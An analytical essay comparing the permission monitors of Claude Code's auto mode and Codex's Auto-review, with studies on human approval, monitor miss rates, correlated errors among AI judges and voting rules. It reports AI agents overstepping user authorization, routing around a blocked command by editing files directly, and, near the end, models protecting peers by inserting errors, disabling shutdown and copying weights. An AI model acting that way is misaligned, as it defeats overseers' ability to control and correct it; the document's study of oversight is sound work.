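With Auto-review, the user got three questions instead of being interrupted for all 720 requests, as she would have been with manual approval. The agent and the reviewer settled the other four cases without her, and she may not have noticed, although the Codex app displays each review and its result.

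The snapshot doesn't measure how many of the 720 decisions were correct, or how many of the 713 approvals users would have objected to. The four safer routes may have given users what they wanted, or something slightly different that they didn't check.

The reviewer refused about 1% of requests (7 of 720), which helps show how the denial limits would affect a long run. At that rate, 50 reviews would contain half a refusal on average, so ten would be a sign of something unusual. Claude Code's limit is 20 denials in total, and old denials never expire. If its classifier also refused 1% of the actions it reviewed, which is only an assumption, a session would reach the limit after roughly 2,000 reviews even if nothing had changed. For an agent that runs for weeks, the total partly measures how long it has been working.

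### The two systems compared

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Routine actions | Run without review if they only read, or edit most files in the project folder | Run without review inside the sandbox |
| Commands under an outright ban | The deny rule prevails in every mode | The "forbidden" rule prevails, without a prompt |
| Gravest actions that reach the reviewer | A hard denial prevails over the user's request | The policy refuses critical-risk actions |
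| Serious actions that the user may authorize | The user prevails if she asks for the exact action, or if an allow entry covers it | The user prevails if the reviewer finds enough authorization and no deny rule matches |
| What counts as consent | A message that directly and specifically describes the action | Authorization that the reviewer judges sufficient for the risk |
| No verdict or a timeout | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run, and after a timeout the agent learns that this doesn't prove it unsafe |
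| The user's recourse after a denial | Ask for the action explicitly, or mark it for retry | "/approve" for one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |
| Repeated denials | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code prompts the user; an unattended run continues without the action | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |
| Who can change the rules | Administrators and developers; a developer's exception can clear an organization's soft denial | Administrators and users; administrators' requirements take precedence |

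Under both systems the user can authorize a serious action, but the reviewer decides whether her words amount to authorization, so it can block an action she is sure she permitted. She can usually respond by taking over the review herself. In Claude Code she can switch to Manual mode, and in Codex she can have the approval requests sent to her, unless an administrator has restricted that choice. Deny rules and managed requirements still apply when she does this, so an organization should use them for anything it doesn't want to leave to her.

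Claude Code and Codex differ most clearly in how much authority the organization has over the developer. In Claude Code, a developer's exception overrides the organization's soft denials, whereas in Codex the organization's reviewer policy takes precedence over the developer's. Claude Code's arrangement suits a team whose developers know their systems better than the administrators do, but it would be a poor way to protect a server that several teams share.

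### The forty branches under each system

Suppose the supervisor wrote "clean up old branches" on Monday and left Claude Code in auto mode. On Wednesday the agent issues a command to delete forty branches from the shared server. If the company has a deny rule that matches the command, the rule blocks it.

Without such a rule, the command goes to the classifier. Anthropic says auto mode would block the deletion in the incident this example is based on, because the request was vague and the deletion couldn't be undone. The agent could instead delete the local copies or tell the supervisor what it needs.

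The result would change if the supervisor had already added an exception for old branches to her own settings. The classifier should then allow the command without prompting anyone, even if her company had listed such deletions as a soft denial.

Now suppose there is no exception, and she answers the denial with "Yes, delete those forty from the server." She has named the action and the place, but the classifier may be unable to determine which forty she means. The command includes the names, but the classifier can't compare them with the list she saw, because it receives neither the agent's prose nor the output of its commands. She would do better to put the names in her message.

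The classifier also can't determine from her answer whether a colleague is using one of the branches. An operator could supply that information with a hook that adds a note, such as the date of each branch's last change, to a command's result. Anthropic lets the classifier read such notes.

In Codex, the sandbox first blocks the deletion because the command needs network access. Deleting just the local copies would also require approval, because it changes the folder that Git uses, so this harmless part of the clean-up goes to the reviewer along with the dangerous part.

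The reviewer can read Monday's request and probably the agent's list of branches. It would likely treat forty deletions on a shared server as high-risk, then judge whether "clean up old branches" is enough authorization. The supervisor never explicitly asked for deletions on the server, so the reviewer would probably refuse, though a refusal is less certain than in Claude Code. After a refusal, the agent shouldn't try to delete the branches one at a time or through the server's website, because that would produce the same outcome the reviewer refused.

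The supervisor can then use "/approve" to select the deletion. The reviewer will probably let it through on the retry, unless the policy reserves such deletions. Her approval doesn't cover the new command if the agent has since added branches to the list, but it still applies if the command is unchanged and a colleague has added work to one of the forty branches. The reviewer could check that branch before deciding, but it might not.

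If the supervisor is asleep when the reviewer denies the deletion, the branches stay in place in both systems as long as the reviewer keeps refusing. Codex ends the agent's turn after the third refusal in a row if it keeps requesting the deletion, but an unattended Claude Code agent can keep working and may still be trying to delete the branches when she wakes up.

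## Who is more often right, the monitor or the human?

In both Claude Code and Codex, the reviewer can block a deletion that the supervisor is sure she asked for. This protects her if the reviewer is right more often than she is, and gets in her way if it isn't. Anthropic published a direct comparison of the two in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most individual and team customers.

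### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

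The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
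| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

These counts are enough to work out how many of the dangerous commands each decision rule would have stopped:

| Rule | Commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Either one may veto | 943 | 89.6% |
| The classifier decides alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| The tester decides alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Both must object | 137 | 13.0% |

Letting testers block commands that the classifier allowed would have stopped six more, while letting them approve commands that it blocked would have let 800 more through. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

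The testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A supervisor who answered every prompt from an agent that runs for days would spend most of her time past the 50th prompt.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its choice of test favoured the classifier in at least one respect. Every swapped command was dangerous, so the study doesn't measure how often either party blocks harmless ones, and a classifier that refused everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which leaves out cases like the forty branches, where the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 937 blocks represent far fewer than 937 separate judgments.

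The setting may have made the humans look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose if a command destroyed it. But people who know they are being evaluated might be more careful than usual.

The testers never saw the classifier's verdict, which is the most important limitation when applying these results to a dispute between overseers. The 800 approvals show how often people miss a danger when nobody warns them, but not how often a supervisor would overrule a flag after reading it.

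Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that auto mode is safer than constant permission prompts, but he notes that 11% of the harmful commands still got through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if only 1 action in 1,000 were harmful, someone with perfect judgment would approve 99.9% of actions.

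The planted commands are better evidence. Testers refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. If the two groups are comparable, people notice danger more often than chance but still miss most of it.

Since the same users reject 39% of plans, an approved plan may say more about what the supervisor wants than dozens of approved commands.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relies on self-reports and its sample wasn't representative, but it is evidence against the idea that knowing about the risk is enough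 to make someone check.

When people do look at a request, they may look at only part of it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8% of participants checked the file that the request named, and 25.2% focused on the command or the title. Neither check would reveal that a colleague had started using one of the forty branches.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

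### The monitors' own mistakes

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and found a false alarm rate of 0.4%, or about 40 actions. It also tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized while trying to help. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about nine actions. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

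In most of these misses, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to the action rather than how dangerous it was. For example, it sometimes relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

Given the 17%, Anthropic considers the classifier a large improvement for a user who had turned off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews each action. In August it still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Anthropic's assessment is consistent with the tester study if few people keep reviewing each action carefully for long.

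Trębacz and colleagues report recall for Codex's Auto-review, meaning the share of harmful cases it catches. It caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks by planted instructions. Both sets were synthetic, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous cases. The 99.3% covers only three kinds of attack. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the extra misses weren't serious. On the hard part of MonitoringBench, where a run counts as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it, recall was 96.1%.

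OpenAI's measure of false alarms has a different weakness, because it relies on users' approvals and users approve nearly everything. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but this agreement doesn't show that its verdicts were correct.

The results look much worse when the user's request is ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the target, extent or risk of the action unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the ones it should have stopped. This is partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode's classifier doesn't review. On clean-up tasks, auto mode let through 92.9% of the actions it should have stopped, because agents that couldn't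 use the normal command edited the underlying files instead.

Even on the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they tested it on a different, deliberately difficult set of tasks. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their test in April. After two weeks of simulated attacks by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code it protects.

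| Monitor | Test | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Claude Code | 1,053 prompts in the tester study | 11% | |
| Claude Code | Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | 7% | |
| Claude Code | 160 reviewed actions on ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
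| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | |
| Codex | Three kinds of attack by planted instructions | 0.7% | |
| Codex | MonitoringBench, hard part | 3.9% | |
| Codex | Requests that users had approved | | 0.9%, if all were harmless |

These monitors do well when the danger is visible in the command but badly when it depends on what the user meant, so a single error rate for them would be misleading.

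In a third kind of case, a command is dangerous because of the code it runs. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a command that deletes temporary build files in one project but, because of a different settings file, deletes the source code and its history in another. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Monitors that judged only the text tended to treat a dangerous command and its twin alike. In the six existing systems tested, 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, depending on the system.

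The researchers' own monitor judges a command by what it did in a trial run. With this monitor, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1% of the matching harmless tasks. The researchers also built the test, but the direction of the results is to be expected, because better evidence can lower both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A stricter threshold cannot lower both.

### What a flag and an approval are worth

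Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful and that the monitor has Anthropic's published rates, missing 17% of harmful actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are harmful, and the monitor flags 830 of them. It also flags 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of the 4,826 flagged actions, then, about 17% are harmful. (It is a coincidence that the miss rate is also 17%.)

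This is an application of Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

P(harm | flag) = (1 − *m*)*p* / [(1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The flag raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 17%, more than a hundredfold, but most flags are still false alarms. Whether 17% is enough to stop an action depends on how bad it would be to stop a harmless action compared with allowing a harmful one.

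Suppose a supervisor who hasn't seen the flags also reviews these actions. She would approve 717 of the 830 harmful actions if she approved them at the testers' rate of 86.4%, and 3,876 of the 3,996 harmless ones if she approved them at ordinary users' rate of 97%. About 16% of the actions that were both flagged and approved (717 of 4,593) would then be harmful.

So her approval has lowered the probability of harm only from about 17% to about 16%. The change is small because she would probably have approved the action whether or not it was harmful. Her refusal would be much stronger evidence, since nearly half of the flagged actions she refused (113 of about 233) would be harmful.

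The calculation combines a miss rate from 52 overeager actions, a false alarm rate from Anthropic's employees, one approval rate from paid testers and another from Claude Code's users. The share of harmful actions is an assumption. If it were 1 in 100, the flag would raise the probability of harm to 68%, and the approval would lower it to 65%. If it were 1 in 10,000, the two figures would be 2.0% and 1.8%. The probability of harm after a flag therefore depends heavily on the assumed share, but the approval changes it little in any of these cases.

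The false alarm rate also matters a great deal. If it were 1% instead of 0.4%, a flag would mean only about an 8% chance of harm.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the supervisor make independent errors. Among harmful actions, the supervisor would then be as likely to approve one that the monitor flagged as one that it missed, and the same would hold among harmless actions. In the tester study, testers approved 800 of the 937 harmful commands that the classifier blocked, or 85.4%, which is close enough to the overall 86.4% that the result hardly changes. The study included no harmless actions, so it can't test the assumption for them. A harmless action that sets off a monitor may well look alarming to a person too. If supervisors approved only 86% of these, about the same rate as for harmful actions, their approval would carry almost no information.

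None of this transfers easily to the forty branches. A bulk deletion on a shared server is much more likely to be harmful than a typical action, so the starting probability should be higher than 1 in 1,000. But the classifier did badly on ambiguous requests like "clean up old branches". In the test by Ji and colleagues, it blocked 29.7% of the actions it should have blocked and 31.9% of the ones it should have allowed. At those rates, a flag is no evidence that the user didn't authorize the action. The monitor could still be right that the deletion is irreversible.

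### When the supervisor sees the flag

An informed override should be more reliable than an approval from someone who was clicking through prompts, because the supervisor has a single flagged case and a reason to look at it. Flags would also be rare, at about one for every 200 actions at the rates above.

A supervisor's verdict is informative to the extent that she approves harmless actions more often than harmful ones. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 24.2% of forbidden requests when the display explained the consequences. If a supervisor approved the same share of harmful flagged actions and 97% of harmless ones, the probability that a flagged action was harmful would fall from 17% to about 5% once she approved it. But those volunteers did not see a monitor's flag, and people who refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too.

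A visible warning seems to make people look more closely, at least for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail, but they found and fixed only 28 of the 71 that passed. They caught 12 of 24 of these hidden defects when one came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning doesn't keep a supervisor alert for long.

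The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a much better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Advanced programmers caught the defect more often than beginners, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A system that logs overrides would do better to record how long the supervisor looked and what she checked than how sure she was.

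More information can also increase confidence without improving judgment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flag should therefore point to something the supervisor can check, such as the date of the last change to a branch, because a plausible account of the agent's reasoning may just reassure her.

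Bail decisions offer real-world evidence about informed overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

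The comparison is limited because a judge has to predict what a stranger will do, while a supervisor who overrides a flag about authorization is reporting her own intention. But if the flag is about whether the branches contain unsaved work, she is in much the same position as the judges. It would make sense to record how her past overrides turned out, since the average doesn't show the large differences between people.

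### Humans and machines deciding together

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to overlook problems the system fails to flag and to follow wrong advice. The report describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

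The first form would lead a supervisor to approve an action because the monitor had not flagged it. This matters most when the monitor misses something, because she is then the only remaining protection.

The supervisor makes the opposite mistake when she overrides a correct flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on identification tasks in which an AI system might contradict their first answer. Participants switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. A supervisor who has already approved the branch deletion also has a first answer to defend, so she may be too slow to accept a flag.

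Advice can make experts less accurate too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with an AI system's help and changed their verdict to match it in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, a small net loss of nine correct assessments.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, humans and AI together did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

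The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. Where the human was better alone, adding the AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better alone, adding the human made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
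| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the systems they examined, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as happens when a supervisor can override a monitor.

The disadvantage has also been found with newer systems, although the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update to that analysis, used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured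 effects, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Both analyses average over very different tasks, few of which resemble a dispute about an agent's command. They are still a reason to ask who is better at the particular question in dispute before giving either party the final decision. The classifier did far better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands, so the hotel reviews are the closer parallel there, and a supervisor who can freely override the classifier will probably make the result worse. But the supervisor knows more than any monitor could about what she meant by "clean up old branches".

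The 2026 analysis found better results when humans and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis had too few such experiments to tell whether dividing the work helps. In the case of the forty branches, the 2026 finding supports letting a monitor that can check the server determine its state, and asking the supervisor only what she meant.

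## Does agreement among several monitors or peer agents settle the matter?

An operator who doesn't trust a single monitor can add more and count the verdicts. If four more monitors also flagged the deletion of the forty branches, how much their agreement strengthened the case against it would depend on whether all five would have made the same mistake.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for counting verdicts is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns *n* voters, where *n* is odd, who choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. The votes are also independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

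*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Under these conditions, *P* rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

Suppose three monitors each give the right verdict 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five monitors the figure is 94.2%.

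If *p* is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and a larger group is wrong more often. This is a danger with monitors, because a monitor can be right about nearly all actions and still miss most of the harmful ones. Three independent monitors that each blocked 29.7% of unauthorized actions, as Claude Code's did in the test by Ji and colleagues, would block only about 21% by majority vote. Before relying on a majority, an operator should check that each monitor is right more often than not on the kind of case in dispute.

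### Correlated errors and effective votes

The theorem also fails if the voters tend to make mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors). Suppose the three monitors share a single verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. The majority is then right 84.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% if they always judge independently. If they always share a verdict, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single monitor.

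Monitors can make the same mistakes because they were trained similarly or because they all lack the same information. Five monitors with access to the deletion command but not the server can't detect that a colleague put new work on a branch on Tuesday, even if five different companies built them.

A formula from survey statistics estimates how much independent information a group provides. The average of *n* independent measurements, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of measurements has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger, at σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The number of independent measurements that would give the same variance is

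*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The number of "effective votes" in a panel of monitors depends on the panel's size and on ρ, the average correlation between the errors of two members. Five monitors with ρ = 0.4 have 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or about 1.9, effective votes. Twenty have 2.3, and adding more cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.5. Two monitors with ρ = 0.1 have 1.8, almost as many as the five. An operator may therefore gain more from one monitor that uses different evidence, such as a trial run of the command, than from several more that read the same text.

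### Nine models with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine AI models from seven companies made the same errors. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. The first five models alone provided 1.96.

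The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli also simulated models with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the real panel, at 71.8%, and better on two further sets of 1,000 items (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). However, an operator wouldn't necessarily know in advance which model was best.

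Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped, because weighting can't supply information that the whole panel lacks.

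Some of the apparent errors may reflect ambiguity, because the human annotators often disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the models still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ in code review, and that newer models may have less correlated errors.

### Unanimous panels and split panels

Agreement among judges is still some evidence that they are right. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. If the models' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, but it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

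In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested judges on something closer to an agent's work. They cut recorded agent runs short at a risky moment, sometimes after changing the circumstances, and had a model produce the next step. Five AI judges then decided whether that step was safe. For 84 of these steps, they compared the panel's verdict with a label based on three people's judgments.

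| Panel | What it judged | Right when unanimous | Right when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 1,000 pairs of sentences | 90.9% of 319 | 63.1% of 681 |
| Five models (Shang and colleagues) | 84 next steps by agents | 97.4% of 38 | 63.0% of 46 |

In the second test, the majority of a split panel was right in 29 of 46 cases. With so few cases, the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 75%, and guessing between "safe" and "unsafe" would be right about half the time. The unanimous result comes from only 38 cases, so the true accuracy of unanimous panels could be as low as 87%. The researchers also gave the judges a written explanation of the risk in each scenario, an advantage most monitors don't have.

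Counting verdicts is least reliable when overseers disagree, which is when an operator most needs it. The operator shouldn't rely much on a three-to-two vote and can send such cases to an arbiter instead.

Verdicts can also be stable without being correct. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) used three models to grade answers about office documents. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict as the full panel on 78–89% of the claims they checked. This measures how much the verdict depends on the choice of judges, but agreement would also be very high if all three judges made the same mistakes.

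### Outvoting the judge who saw the problem

Majority voting can also discard the most useful verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave three AI judges factual claims and human-collected evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long N95 use by patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%, but the dataset's label was "conflicting".

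A majority of the three judges wrongly chose one side on 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. Xu had complete votes for 27 of these cases. In 14, all three judges made the same mistake. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third who had declined to take a side. So almost half of these errors came from combining the verdicts by majority vote.

Xu then tried a different rule, under which a single vote for "conflicting" prevents the panel from taking a side:

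| Result | Majority | Any judge can raise the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims labelled as conflicting | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| Conflicting claims on which the panel took a side | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| One-sided claims labelled correctly | 78% | 67% |

The new rule caught more conflicts but made the panel worse on claims where the evidence pointed one way. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how common conflicts are. Xu's set contained 150 conflicting claims and 100 one-sided ones, but if only 1 claim in 100 were conflicting, the rule would correct about 1 verdict for every 90 it made wrong. An operator might still accept this if missing a conflict could destroy a colleague's work and a needless question took only a minute.

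Requiring more confidence from the judges would not have solved the problem. Their average confidence was 90% when the panel wrongly took a side and 93% when it correctly took one, so there was no useful threshold for separating the two cases.

Asking monitors a different question may help more. Xu tested newer models individually and then asked each one, in a fresh session, whether the evidence materially supported both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims that they had judged correctly, the two models reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The check failed Xu's validity test for two other models, so it may not work for every monitor. Still, the results suggest that operators should ask monitors what evidence they see against an action as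 well as whether to halt it.

Xu relied on the dataset's labels without completing an independent check of them. The experiment measured judgments about factual claims, so it can't show how often a majority would wrongly let a live agent continue.

### The price of many vetoes

Giving every monitor a veto prevents a majority from overruling the one monitor that noticed a problem. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on computer code, using juries of AI models. Six models each wrote one database query for each of 82 requests, producing 492 queries. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten test databases. The researchers then formed every possible jury of one to six of the same models. A jury accepted a query only if all its members judged it correct.

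Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three accepted somewhat fewer wrong queries and still accepted most of the correct ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more of the correct ones. Juries with weaker models tended to do worse. Ullah and Serwadda didn't test majority voting, so their results can't show whether it works better than the rule they used.

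The cost in false alarms is easy to calculate. If each of *n* independent monitors has a false alarm rate of *f*, the chance that at least one of them halts a harmless action is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

At Anthropic's published false-positive rate of 0.4%, one monitor would halt 4 of every 1,000 harmless actions. Five independent monitors with the same rate would halt about 20 if any one of them could halt an action.

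In return, they would miss fewer harmful actions. The table compares three rules for five such monitors, assuming each also misses 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did on its overeager cases. In the last two columns, the monitors share a single verdict 39% of the time and judge independently otherwise, which gives about the correlation Kohli measured.

| The action halts after | Miss rate, independent | False halts per 1,000, independent | Miss rate, partly shared | False halts per 1,000, partly shared |
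|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 0.01% | 20 | 6.6% | 14 |
| Two flags | 0.4% | 0.2 | 6.9% | 1.7 |
| Three flags | 3.7% | under 0.01 | 8.9% | 1.6 |

If the monitors were independent, requiring two flags to halt an action would almost eliminate both missed harm and halts of harmless actions. When the monitors partly share their verdicts, most of this benefit disappears, although five monitors still do better than one. In that case, letting any one monitor halt an action catches hardly more harm than requiring two flags, but it halts about eight times as many harmless actions.

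Real monitors might miss the same harmful actions, because none of them has access to the server, yet raise false alarms over different harmless ones. The operator would then face all the extra halts and get little protection in return.

The extra false alarms also make each flag weaker evidence of harm. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a flag from a single monitor means about a 17% chance of harm. If any of five independent monitors can raise the flag, that chance falls to about 5%, and the supervisor receives roughly four times as many flags.

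Giving each monitor a veto makes more sense than requiring two flags when the monitors check for different things and each has a very low false alarm rate. If one monitor looks for leaked passwords and another for destructive commands, only one of them can be expected to notice a given danger, so requiring a second flag would disable both.

### Why peer agents are weak witnesses for one another

Peer agents can be convenient reviewers because they are already working on the project, but they often run on the same model as the agent they review, read the same files and work towards the same result. If a false statement in a shared file misleads one of them, it may mislead them all.

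When models reviewed their own work in Ullah and Serwadda's study, the strongest could often tell their correct queries from their wrong ones, but codellama:34b, one of the weaker models, had almost no ability to do so. A peer that runs on the same model and has the same context would face a similar test. An operator should therefore measure how well a model reviews output from the same model before counting its verdict separately.

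A shared goal can bias a peer agent even when its judgment is good. The peer in the branch case needs the clean-up for its tests, so it has a reason to find nothing wrong with the list. Separate context windows, as in Claude Code's teams, may at least keep one agent's mistake from spreading to the others, but the peer may then not have seen Monday's request.

There is also evidence that models sometimes protect other models from correction. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 ICML conference paper, describes tests of eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with another model but never asked it to protect that model. All eight still did things that protected the other model, such as introducing errors into their answers, disabling a shutdown process or copying the other model's weights (the numbers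 that make up a trained model) to another location. This happened even when a model recognized that its peer was uncooperative, but was more pronounced with cooperative peers.

The highest rate was 99%. The researchers designed the situations to look for this behaviour, so the results don't show how often a peer reviewer in an ordinary coding project would do the same.

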